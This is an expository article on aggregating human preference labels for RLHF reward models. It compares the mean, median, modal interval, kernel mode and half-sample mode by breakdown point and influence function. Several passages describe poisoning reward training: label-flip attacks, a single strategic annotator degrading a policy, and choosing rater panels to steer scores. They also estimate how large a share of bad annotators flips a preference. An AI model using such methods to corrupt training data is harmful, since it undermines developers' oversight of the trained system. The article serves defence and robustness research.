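# Mode versus mean in aggregating human preference labels: resistance to adversarial annotators

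## How do human preference labels become a reward, and where are they averaged?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Each judgement is called a preference label, and the person who gives it is called an annotator. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which scores any output, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with the success of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, and developers use it mostly for qualities such as style and helpfulness that are hard to specify in advance.

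Annotators disagree, and some of them are wrong. The standard training method combines their judgements into one score in a way that amounts to taking a mean, which a few bad values can shift because every value counts. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when part of the data is bad, has alternatives. Some of these estimate the mode (the most common value), and some mode estimators stay within bounds until half the data is bad. Combining preference labels by mode might therefore keep a minority of biased or malicious annotators from steering the reward. Whether it would depends on what the labels look like and where the averaging happens.

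### One comparison, start to finish

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic documented case of turning preference labels into a reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge outputs. One sample prompt asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. The language model writes several such stories, and a labeller ranks four to nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of four contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. If the labeller puts story A above story B, that comparison is one preference label.

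The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single number. It computes a score for each story, r(A) and r(B), and training adjusts its parameters to push r(A) above r(B), using comparisons from about 33,000 prompts. Then the original language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The labellers take no part in this last stage, which uses the reward model's scores in place of their judgments.

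Errors in the reward can grow at this point. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) works through an idealised case in which the trained model produces an output with probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(βr), where r is the output's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the gap between two rewards is off by 1, the odds between the two outputs are off by a factor of e^β.

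Labellers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so two labellers would have given opposite labels to roughly one pair of responses in four.

### Where the mean comes in

To get from labels to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that an annotator prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

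Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference matters: adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Training picks the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

ℓ(r) = Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

with one term for every label.

Now suppose that K annotators label the same pair and k of them prefer A. Write m for the margin r(A) − r(B), and suppose m is free, so that no other comparison constrains it. The log-likelihood is then

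ℓ(m) = k log σ(m) + (K − k) log(1 − σ(m)).

Its derivative is k − Kσ(m), which is zero when σ(m) = k/K. Solving for the margin gives

m = log(k / (K − k)).

Code a label as 1 if it favours A and 0 if it favours B, and k/K is simply the mean of the labels. The fitted margin is the log-odds of that mean, and nothing else about the labels enters. If four of five annotators prefer A, the margin is log 4, about 1.39. Change one of those four labels and it drops to log 1.5, about 0.41, so a single label out of five has removed some 70% of it. (If all five agree, the formula gives infinity, and only the other comparisons or some limit on the training keep the margin finite.)

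In a real reward model, all pairs share one set of parameters, so each pair's margin cannot be set independently. A pair may also have only one label. The averaging therefore spreads over many comparisons. Halpern and colleagues show this for a single prompt where each response can take any reward. At the optimum, a response's fitted chance of beating a randomly drawn rival equals the share of the population that prefers it to such a rival. That share is the response's Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, and the trained rewards rank responses exactly by it. The reward ranking thus still depends on a mean, taken over annotators and rivals together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on the rule for combining them, rather than a neutral "human preference".

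### Mean, median and mode

Some developers also average the labels explicitly before any training. For NVIDIA's dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators judged most pairs of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Suppose five annotators give −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The mean (the sum divided by five) is 0.2, the median (the middle value) is 1, and the mode (the most frequent value) is 2.

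| Labels | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| −3, −3, 1, 2, 2 | −0.2 | 1 | tie: −3 and 2 |
| direction only: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, one annotator has moved from −1 to −3. The mean changes sign, so the other response wins, while the median does not change. The mode ends in a tie, which points to its particular weakness. It is sensitive to how many bad labels agree, though not to how extreme they are.

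Wang and colleagues used a method between a mean and a mode. They averaged the three labels closest together and rounded the result, but discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. In their example, the labels −3, −1, 2 and 3 have no mode because no value repeats, and the pair is discarded because the closest three labels span four points. They also discarded pairs that rounded to zero. Labels of −1, −1 and 1 average about −0.3 and so are discarded, though the mode would have been −1. Keeping the closest three labels and dropping widely spread pairs raised a standard index of agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.843. But removing labels that disagree almost guarantees higher agreement, whether or not those labels were mistaken.

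When labels have only two possible values, as in the last row, the median and the mode are both the majority vote. This is the usual case. Lambert reports that the common practice is to reduce graded scales to which response was preferred before training. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent deployments take the majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley-Terry, so these deployments already use a form of the mode.

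### Three kinds of bad label

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) lists personal bias, ambiguous context, lack of training and malice as causes of incorrect labels. The choice between mean and mode depends on how the errors relate to one another.

The mildest case is random error, where annotators misread, guess or press the wrong key independently of one another. If a share p of the population prefers A, the mean of m independent labels is an unbiased estimate of p with variance p(1 − p)/m, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains, so it converges to p as m grows. But if every annotator flips the intended binary label with probability e, the mean converges to 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2), which is closer to one half than p is. With p at 80% and one label in ten flipped, it converges to 74%. This understates the margin, but the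 option most people prefer still wins as long as e is below one half.

Systematic error pushes labels in one direction. Suppose 60% of careful annotators prefer A, but a fifth of all annotators always pick the longer answer, which is B. A's expected share of the labels is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. A wins a majority vote about 46% of the time with five labels, but less than 1% of the time with 5,000. More data makes the outcome worse because the mean converges on 48% instead of 60%.

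Such leanings are common. Lambert's list includes preferences for length, certain formatting and flattery. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. This may reflect a habit of favouring whichever response they read last, though Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions could shift a whole workforce's judgements in one direction. This is a hypothesis to test, with no measured effect so far. Still, as they point out, a shift common to all annotators survives aggregation even when they work independently, and if their errors are also correlated, the labels carry less information than the same number of independent labels would.

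Asking for second opinions does not solve this. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that checks a label favouring the longer response by consulting further judges who share the same taste, and each one confirms the label. A procedure that treats these confirmations as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. AI judges make the problem more pressing. They cost less than a cent per label, compared with a dollar or more for a person, and Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" while synthetic labels are low-noise and high-bias. Buying more labels does not remove that bias.

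Adversarial annotators choose their labels to change the result, possibly working together. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, define the threat as an attacker who may flip up to a fixed number of labels and picks them to drive training towards a model of the attacker's choosing. This differs from bias because an attacker can use every flip on the pairs that move the model most, whereas an annotator with a taste for length errs wherever length differs. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that for one published method even a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Averaging more labels does not solve the problem if the attackers'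 share of them stays the same.

The contamination share ε simplifies all this to one number by treating a fraction ε of annotators as bad and the remaining 1 − ε as honest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators' inconsistency scores in the PluriHarms dataset vary continuously, with no separate group of bad annotators. A model can also be steered without any bad labels. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) used people's past judgements to choose who rated each item, then trained a model on the mean rating from each item's small panel. On videos of road hazards, this moved the model's scores by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction. Every rating was honest, so an estimator designed to withstand bad labels would have had none to reject.

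### Where a mode could replace the mean

The mode could be applied in three places. The most obvious is the set of labels on a single comparison, where the mode of binary labels is the majority vote. This has no effect unless each pair has several labels, since the majority of one label is that label.

InstructGPT's labellers ranked entire sets of outputs, so one could also take the mode of their whole rankings before splitting them into pairs. Four outputs allow 24 rankings and nine allow 362,880, so identical rankings quickly become rare as the number of outputs grows, and one would have to look for clusters of similar rankings instead.

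Alternatively, one can fit a separate reward to each annotator's labels and combine the fitted rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues do this by taking a median over the parameters of the annotators' rewards. A mode could be used instead. These parameters are vectors of real numbers, which are much closer than a handful of A/B labels to the data for which statisticians developed robust estimators, but each annotator has to supply enough labels to fit a reward.

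The case for trying any of this rests on the breakdown point, the smallest share of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value. A single bad value can do this to the mean of unbounded data, while the best estimators of the mode break down only when half the data is bad. But a learned preference can be wrong without the estimate moving arbitrarily far. In the example of the longer answer, a fifth of the annotators was enough to give B the majority. The question is therefore whether a high-breakdown estimator keeps r(A) above r(B) whenever the honest annotators favour A, if a share ε of all annotators is systematically wrong.

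## What do the breakdown point and the influence function measure?

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 thesis, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave it a simple form for finite samples in 1983. Take a sample of n values and an estimator T, and let someone replace k of the values with anything at all. In the version that Davies and Gather give in *The Breakdown Point* (2007), the breakdown point is

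(1/n) × the smallest k for which sup D(T(original sample), T(sample with k values replaced)) = ∞.

D is the distance between the two estimates, and "sup" means the worst case over every choice of which values to replace and what to replace them with.

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reworks ten differences in extra sleep, in hours, between two drugs: 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 (twice), 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6. The mean is 1.58 and the median is 1.30. If a typist enters 4.6 as 460, the mean rises to 47.1 and the median stays at 1.30. The mean's breakdown point is 1/n because a single bad value, if large enough, can move it any distance.

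The median of ten sorted values is halfway between the fifth and the sixth. Replacing four values with huge numbers leaves the fifth and sixth genuine, but replacing five makes the sixth huge, and therefore the median too. The breakdown point here is 5/10, and for any n it is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. As n grows, this approaches one half, while the mean's breakdown point, 1/n, approaches zero.

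(Published figures for small samples differ because some authors count the most bad values an estimator withstands instead of the fewest that break it. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, do this, and get 1/3 for the median of three values where the formula above gives 2/3.)

When the median fails, it fails suddenly. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups"*, describe a game in which a player starts with 20 values from a standard normal distribution and moves them, one at a time, about 200 units to the right. After nine moves the median is still about zero, but the tenth move shifts it to about 100.

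### Why one half is the limit

A limit makes sense only if T is restricted in some way. For example, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero never breaks down. Xuming He (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a less obvious example, in which any estimator is cut off at −n and n. The estimator can then no longer go to infinity, but that alone doesn't make it robust, and his advice is to remember "the spirit, not the letter" of the definition.

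The usual restriction is translation equivariance, which means that adding c to every value adds c to the estimate. The mean and the median both have this property. The argument that no such estimator can beat one half goes as follows, for even n:

1. Keep half of the sample as it is and add a large number λ to every value in the other half. Call the result Y. It differs from the original sample in n/2 places.
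2. Subtract λ from every value in Y. The half that had moved is back at its original values, and the half that had stayed is now λ too low. Call this sample Z. It also differs from the original in n/2 places.
3. By equivariance, T(Z) = T(Y) − λ. The two estimates are λ apart, so at least one of them is λ/2 or more from the original estimate.
4. λ can be as large as we like. So replacing half the values can push the estimate arbitrarily far, whatever T is.

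For odd n, the same steps work with (n+1)/2 shifted values. The bound is therefore ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, which the median attains. Half the values in Y are far from the other half, and it is impossible to tell from the data which half is the original. *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, makes the same argument for large samples, using an equal mixture of a distribution and its shifted copy.

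The argument for the one-half limit allows the bad half of the data to copy the good half exactly. In *Breakdown and groups*, Davies and Gather (2005) take the values 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 and add a copy of all three, shifted by λ. Every translation-equivariant estimator breaks down on this sample as λ grows. But if the shifted 1.5 is replaced by a shifted 1.51, some equivariant estimators can be constructed that don't break down, although the median still does. Davies and Gather also note that it may be possible to find a few values lying very close to a straight line even when 99% of the data is noise. One half is therefore a limit on what an estimator can guarantee, and estimators that use structure in the data, as estimators of the mode do, may sometimes do better, though annotators who coordinate their labels can create false structure.

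The limit can be lower in several dimensions, which matters for the fitted rewards in the previous section because they are vectors. Suppose we also require the estimate to rotate and stretch with the data (affine equivariance), and the data sit in equal numbers at the three corners of an equilateral triangle. By symmetry, the estimate must be the triangle's centre. If someone drags one corner away to infinity, the estimate must stay at the centre of the stretched triangle, so it goes to infinity too. Corrupting a third of the data is therefore enough to break the estimator. For the corresponding arrangement in k dimensions, Davies and Gather give a figure of 1/(k+1). Some kinds of multidimensional median keep a breakdown point of one half by giving up affine equivariance.

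### The effect of a little bad data

The breakdown point concerns catastrophe. For small amounts of contamination, statisticians use the influence function, which also goes back to Hampel's thesis. Let F be the distribution of the good data and T(F) the value the estimator gives on it. Mix in a small share t of data at a single point x, and write Δₓ for a distribution that puts everything at x. The influence function is

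IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t.

The influence function, IF(x), gives the shift in the estimate per unit of contamination at x. If IF(x) = 2, then 1% of bad data at x moves the estimate by about 0.02.

For the mean, the calculation takes one line. If F has mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − t)μ + tx = μ + t(x − μ), so

IF(x) = x − μ.

The influence of a bad value grows in proportion to its distance, with no upper limit.

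For the median, write m for the median of F and f(m) for the density of the good data there. Suppose the bad value x lies above m. The new median m′ must have half of the mixture below it, and only good data lie there, so (1 − t)F(m′) = 1/2. For small t this makes F(m′) about 1/2 + t/2. Moving to the right from m gains probability at the rate f(m), so the median has to move t/(2f(m)) to pick up the extra t/2. If x lies below m, the shift has the same size in the other direction. Hence

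IF(x) = 1/(2f(m)) for x above m, and −1/(2f(m)) for x below it.

A bad value's influence on the median depends only on which side of the median it falls. For a standard normal distribution, the density at the median, f(m), is about 0.40, so the influence is about ±1.25. Placing one per cent of the data at x = 1,000 shifts the mean by 10 and the median by about 0.0125.

*Short course on robust statistics* (2025) defines two common summaries of this curve. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of IF(x), which measures the greatest effect a small share of bad data can have, per unit of contamination. For a standard normal, it is infinite for the mean and 1.25 for the median. The rejection point is the smallest distance from the centre beyond which IF(x) = 0, so values further out have no effect. Neither the mean nor the median has a finite rejection point, so even a tiny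 share of bad data very far from the centre still moves the median slightly.

Hampel proposed estimators with a finite rejection point. One of them, called 25A, measures distance in units of the median deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. A value's influence rises up to 2.5 units from the centre, stays level up to 4.5, and falls to zero at 9.5, the rejection point. In the sleep data the median deviation is 0.4 hours, so the value 4.6 is about eight units from the centre and has about a quarter of the maximum influence. The 25A estimate is 1.29 hours, compared with a mean of 1.58.

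A rejection point helps against what Hampel called clear outliers, but not against "hidden contamination", which is bad values close enough to the good ones to pass as genuine. An annotator who wants to move a result has good reason to submit values of the second kind.

Robustness also reduces precision when the data are clean. Under standard conditions, the variance of an estimate in a large sample is the average of IF(x)² divided by the sample size n. With standard normal data, this is 1/n for the mean and about 1.57/n for the median, so the median needs about 57% more data for the same precision. One view is that there is usually no good reason to aim for the highest possible breakdown point, because it has to be balanced against an estimator's other qualities.

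### Bounded can still mean wrong

An estimate that has not broken down may still be far from the truth. Suppose the good data are standard normal and a share ε of all the data lies far out to the right. The median b of the mixture again has only good data below it, so (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives

b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

The true median is zero, so b is the error, in standard deviations of the good data.

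| Contamination share ε | Error of the median | Error predicted from the influence function | Where the median lands among the good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 53rd percentile |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 56th |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 63rd |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 71st |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 83rd |
| 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.56 | 91st |

When 5–10% of values are wrong, which Hampel considered normal for scientific and industrial data, the error is small and the influence function predicts it well. *Short course on robust statistics* repeats an old rule of thumb that such predictions are quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it. For the median, those limits are 12.5% and 25%. Beyond these limits, the error grows much faster than the influence function suggests.

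In preference data, these errors can change the winner. Suppose each annotator has a fitted margin r(A) − r(B), and the honest annotators' margins follow a normal distribution centred half a standard deviation in A's favour. About 69% of honest annotators then prefer A. If 30% of all annotators are bad and report huge margins for B, the median moves 0.57 standard deviations towards B and crosses zero, so B wins even though 30% is well below the median's breakdown point of one half. In this example, B wins once the share of bad annotators exceeds about 28%.

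*Short course on robust statistics* proves that no translation-equivariant estimator has a smaller maximum bias than the median here, using an argument similar to the shifting argument above. Two ways of contaminating the same normal distribution can give results that are identical except for a shift of 2b. An equivariant estimator must give answers 2b apart on the two, so it is off by at least b on one of them. The proof needs only that the good data have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. An estimator of the mode can have a smaller error than the median against particular kinds of bad data, but not against all kinds.

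All this assumes that the bad values do not replace particular good ones. An attacker who can see the whole sample and overwrite chosen values does more damage, because each bad value added on one side also removes an honest one from the other. By overwriting the lowest 30% of a large normal sample with huge values, the attacker moves the median to the 80th percentile of the original data, an error of 0.84 standard deviations instead of 0.57. At 40%, the error is 1.28 instead of 0.97. The smaller errors apply to annotators who merely vote badly, and the larger ones to someone who can flip other people's labels. More data does not help much in either case. Against an attacker who overwrites values, the course shows that the unavoidable error for normal data is of the order of ε + √(log(1/δ)/n), where δ is the probability of doing worse, and only the square-root term shrinks as n grows.

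When the share of bad values is close to one half, the median's error is still bounded, but the bound is very weak. Suppose 501 good values come from a normal distribution and 500 bad values lie far to their right. The median is then the largest good value, typically about three standard deviations above the mean of the good data. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives a general bound for k bad values among n, proportional to σ√log(en/(n − 2k)), where σ is the standard deviation of the good data. This bound is finite for every k below n/2 but grows as k approaches n/2.

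For most purposes, it is more useful to know how much bad data it takes to move an estimate by an amount that matters. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines this as the smallest share of values that someone must change to shift the estimate by at least η. Letting η go to infinity gives the classical breakdown point. The paper also considers the inverse, the largest shift that m changed values can cause. In the sleep data, changing one, two, three or four values can shift the median by at most 0.05, 0.3, 0.8 and 2.2 hours, respectively. The threshold breakdown point is therefore 3/10 for a shift of half an hour and 4/10 for a shift of one hour.

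Making the median negative, so that the other drug looks better, takes five changes out of ten. It takes that many because none of the original differences is negative. In the preference example, the honest annotators disagreed more, and 28% was enough. Ke and Avella Medina extend their measure to hypothesis tests, where it measures how many observations must change to reverse the decision. This is much closer than the classical breakdown point to the problem of deciding which of two outputs wins.

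### Where the definition stops working

Davies and Gather stress that the definition of the breakdown point requires that estimates can go to infinity. If the possible values fill a bounded range, as with a correlation or the share of annotators who prefer A, no distance is infinite, so no estimator ever breaks down, however wrong its estimates are. One can repair the definition formally by choosing a value that counts as disastrous and redefining distance so that this value is infinitely far from all the others, but Davies and Gather accept that whether the result makes sense depends on the case.

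Their own test makes them doubt it for correlations. They started with 20 points whose rank correlation was −0.33 and moved one point at a time. After 14 moves, the correlation reached 1, its maximum. At every stage it described the current points reasonably well, and it never collapsed suddenly as the median does at the tenth move.

The breakdown point can also depend on the sample. Davies and Gather's example uses the median deviation, a measure of spread, on eleven values (1.0, 1.1, 1.3 five times, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9). The median is 1.3. Five of the distances from it are zero and the sixth smallest is 0.2, so the median deviation is 0.2. If 1.0 is changed to 1.3, six of the eleven distances are zero, and the median deviation becomes zero. For a measure of spread, zero counts as breakdown because one often has to divide by it. Changing one value is enough to cause breakdown here, so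 the breakdown point is 1/11. If all eleven values had been different, it would have been 5/11.

Repeated values are unavoidable when annotators choose from a six-point scale, though they are rare in precise physical measurements. An estimator such as 25A uses the median deviation to decide how far out a value must lie before ignoring it. With so many repeated ratings, one annotator changing one answer could make the median deviation fall to zero, leaving the estimator without a usable cutoff.

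## How do estimators of the mode work, and how robust are they?

When annotators choose between A and B or use a six-point scale, finding the mode means counting labels. The mode is harder to find for ratings with decimals or margins fitted to each annotator's labels, because two values are rarely equal. The mode of such data is the point where the values are densest. To locate it from a limited sample, an estimator needs a rule for how close values must be to count as agreeing. The modal interval and the kernel mode use a width set in advance. The shorth and the half-sample mode fix the number of values instead, and the data determine the width. This difference explains most of how the four estimators respond to bad values.

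### The modal interval

Herman Chernoff introduced the simplest mode estimator in 1964, as *On Mean Estimation for Heteroscedastic Random Variables* (2020) recounts. The estimate is the midpoint of the interval of fixed width w that contains the most values.

Suppose five honest annotators rate an output 4.2, 4.8, 5.1, 5.5 and 6.0. An interval of width 0.8 holds at most three of them (4.8, 5.1 and 5.5), so the estimate is about 5.15. If three bad annotators all enter 100, an interval around 100 also holds three ratings, and the two positions tie. Three bad ratings out of eight, or 37.5%, are therefore enough for breakdown. An interval of width 1.25 holds four of the honest ratings, so breakdown takes four bad ratings out of nine, and an interval of width 2 holds all five, so breakdown takes five out of ten.

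The general formula follows from the same count. Let P be the share of honest values that the fullest honest interval contains, and let ε be the contamination share. That interval then holds (1 − ε)P of the whole sample. The attackers do best by putting all their values at one distant point, where an interval holds ε of the sample. The estimate breaks down when ε reaches (1 − ε)P, which gives

breakdown point = P/(1 + P).

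With P = 3/5 this is 3/8, as in the example. Bickel and Frühwirth derive the formula in *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode*. They point out that the breakdown point reaches one half only if P = 1, when the interval is wide enough to cover every honest value and its midpoint is a very poor guide to the mode. The formula gives the following figures for normally distributed honest values.

| Interval width (standard deviations) | Honest share inside, P | Breakdown point |
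|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 7% |
| 1 | 38% | 28% |
| 2 | 68% | 41% |
| 4 | 95% | 49% |

A narrow interval away from the centre can also contain the most values by chance. Among 100 honest values, an interval of width 0.2 at the centre contains eight on average, and one placed a standard deviation away contains five. The difference between the two counts typically varies by three or four from sample to sample, so the off-centre interval often contains more. With a width of 2, the averages are 68 and 48 and the difference varies by about seven, so such a large error is rare. *On Mean Estimation for Heteroscedastic Random Variables* therefore requires a width large enough for the densest interval to contain the true centre despite random fluctuations.

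### The kernel mode

The modal interval counts a value as either in or out. The kernel mode, which goes back to Emanuel Parzen in 1962, uses a smooth version of the same idea. Place a small bump on each value, add up the bumps, and take the highest point of the total. If K is the shape of the bump and h its width (the bandwidth), the total is an estimate of the density:

f̂(x) = (1/(nh)) Σ K((x − Xᵢ)/h).

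The kernel mode is also an M-estimator, the standard type of estimator in robust statistics, and Chacón and Fernández Serrano (2024) build on this fact in *Mode-based estimation of the center of symmetry*. An M-estimator chooses θ to minimise a total penalty Σ ρ(Xᵢ − θ). The penalty ρ(x) = x² gives the mean, and ρ(x) = |x| gives the median. Setting ρ(x) = −K(x/h)/h gives the kernel mode, because maximising a sum of bumps is the same as minimising its negative.

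The slope of the penalty determines how strongly a value pulls on the estimate. With a Gaussian (bell-shaped) bump, the slope grows up to a distance of h from the estimate and then falls towards zero, unlike the slope for the mean or the median. Statisticians call estimators with this property redescending, and Hampel's 25A is another example.

The influence function shows this exactly. Write K_h(x) for K(x/h)/h. At the highest point of the smoothed density, the slope is zero, so E[K_h′(X − θ)] = 0. Now mix in a small share t of bad data at x. The new estimate θ_t satisfies

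(1 − t) E[K_h′(X − θ_t)] + t K_h′(x − θ_t) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 0 gives

IF(x) = K_h′(x − θ) / E[K_h″(X − θ)].

The numerator is the slope of the bump at the bad value's distance. The denominator is the curvature of the smoothed density at its peak, so a sharp peak is harder to move than a flat one. For a Gaussian bump and standard normal data, the formula becomes

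IF(x) = x (1 + 1/h²)^(3/2) exp(−x²/(2h²)).

With h = 0.5, a bad value half a standard deviation from the centre has an influence of 3.4. At one standard deviation the influence is 1.5, and at two it is below 0.01. The median's influence is 1.25 at all three distances. A distant value therefore has almost no effect on the kernel mode, while a nearby one has almost three times as much effect as it has on the median. (A Gaussian bump never quite reaches zero, so strictly speaking it has no finite rejection point. Bumps that end at a fixed distance do have one.)

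### What the bandwidth changes

The kernel mode's breakdown point has the same form as the modal interval's. David Tyler (2005), in another *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a formula that Peter Huber proved in 1984. If each bump is scaled to a height of 1 and Q is the average height of the honest values' bumps at the estimate, the breakdown point is Q/(1 + Q). For standard normal data and a Gaussian bump with standard deviation h, Q = h/√(1 + h²).

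Under the same assumptions, *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing* (Frühwirth and Waltenberger, 2010) gives a variance which in terms of h is (1 + h²)³ / (n h³(2 + h²)^(3/2)). The three formulas give the table below, with h in standard deviations of the honest data.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Largest influence of a bad value | Variance × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel mode, h = 2 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 1.06 |
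| Kernel mode, h = 1 | 0.41 | 1.7 | 1.54 |
| Kernel mode, h = 0.5 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Kernel mode, h = 0.25 | 0.20 | 10.6 | 25.9 |
| Median | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.57 |

A small bandwidth makes everything in the table worse. The variance rises because the estimate lies where the slope of the estimated density is zero, and narrow bumps make that slope noisy. The true density is almost flat near a rounded peak, so even a small error in the slope moves the estimate a long way. Chacón and Fernández Serrano prove that the variance grows as 1/h³ as the bandwidth h shrinks, so halving a small bandwidth multiplies the variance by about eight.

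The only advantage of a small bandwidth h is that it narrows the range of positions where a bad value can noticeably shift the estimate. With h = 2, a bad value four standard deviations out still has an influence of 0.76, but with h = 0.5 it has practically none. As h grows, the kernel mode approaches the mean.

Tyler shows how an estimate of the mode can fail when the bandwidth is small. In his simulated data, 80% of the values are standard normal and 20% form a tight group around 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a small bandwidth, the highest peak is in the smaller group, so moving that group towards infinity moves the estimate too. By the formula for the density, this happens at bandwidths below about 0.24. With a larger bandwidth, the highest peak is among the 80%.

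The amount of contamination the kernel mode withstands in practice thus depends on how the bandwidth is set. *A Statistical Learning Approach to Modal Regression* (2017) extends Huber's formula to regression, where the mode varies with the inputs. Drawing on Huber's work, it suggests that the breakdown point typically exceeds 49% if the sample alone determines the bandwidth. Bickel and Frühwirth used a rule that also narrows the bandwidth as the sample grows, and found a breakdown point near 25% in simulations with normal data.

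Bad data can affect the bandwidth too. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) shows that the usual robust measures of spread, including the median deviation, are generally wrong under contamination. They are typically too large. Overestimating the spread makes a redescending estimator harder to break, but it also widens the range within which bad values have influence.

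Chacón and Fernández Serrano choose both the bandwidth and the shape of the bump from the data, to minimise the estimated variance. Their procedure starts at the median and repeatedly takes a weighted mean, with lower weights for values further from the current estimate. For the values −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11, the mean is 3 and the median is 1. The procedure gives 11 zero weight from the first step and 10 zero weight from the second, and the estimate settles at 0, the centre of the other five values. They say that starting from the median preserves the median's breakdown point.

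In their simulations, this version was much more precise than the table might suggest. With 10,000 normal values, its mean squared error equalled the mean's and was 38% below the median's. When a tenth of the values came from a distribution 100 times as wide, its mean squared error was 36–44% below the median's. But these tests used symmetric distributions, while bad annotators who favour one output shift the data in one direction. The best bandwidth for the contaminated data was also wide, at about 4.3 standard deviations of the main group. A bad value three standard deviations from the centre would keep about 90% of the weight of a value at the centre, so this estimator treats bad values near the honest data much as a mean would.

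They also tried it on Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882, two of which were far too low. The mean is 26.2 (in Newcomb's coded units), the median 27 and the kernel mode 27.75. All three are below the modern value of 33, as were most of the measurements.

### The shorth and the half-sample mode

The shorth avoids the choice of width. Find the shortest interval that contains at least half of the values, and take the mean of the values inside it, as *Mixed-rates asymptotics* (2008) defines it. *Estimating location parameters in entangled single-sample distributions* (2019) gives a version of the shorth error guarantees similar to the modal interval's, without the extra step of finding a good width. (Names vary. Poncet (2019), in *Mode Estimation*, the manual for a package in the statistical language R, uses "shorth" for the midpoint of the interval.)

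Half of the data is a lot, though, and on skewed data the shortest half extends much further on one side of the mode than on the other. The half-sample mode, an idea that Robertson and Cryer published in 1974, repeats the halving to get closer to the peak. Bickel and Frühwirth's algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the n values.
2. Among all runs of n/2 neighbouring values (rounded up), find the run with the smallest range and discard everything else.
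3. Repeat step 2 on the remaining values until at most three are left.
4. If two values are left, average them. If three are left, average the two that are closer together, or take the middle one if the gaps are equal.

If two runs are equally short, this algorithm keeps the first, which has the lower values. That hardly matters for precise measurements, but on a coarse rating scale many runs have zero length, so the rule would favour low ratings. For example, it gives 1 for the ratings 1, 1, 3 and 3. Poncet's package averages ties by default but lets the user choose another way to treat them.

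The half-sample mode has a breakdown point of one half. Bickel and Frühwirth's proof, for even n, goes like this:

1. Suppose fewer than n/2 of the values are bad. Then any run of n/2 values contains at least one honest value.
2. More than n/2 values are honest, so some run of n/2 values is no longer than the range R of the honest values (the largest minus the smallest). The shortest run cannot be longer than that either.
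3. The shortest run therefore contains an honest value and is at most R long, so everything in it lies within R of the honest range.
4. Later steps only select from within this run. The final estimate is at most R below the smallest honest value or R above the largest, whatever the bad values are.

If half of the values are bad, they can all be identical and far from the rest. They then form a run of zero length, and the estimate equals their shared value. The shorth depends on the same first step and has the same breakdown point.

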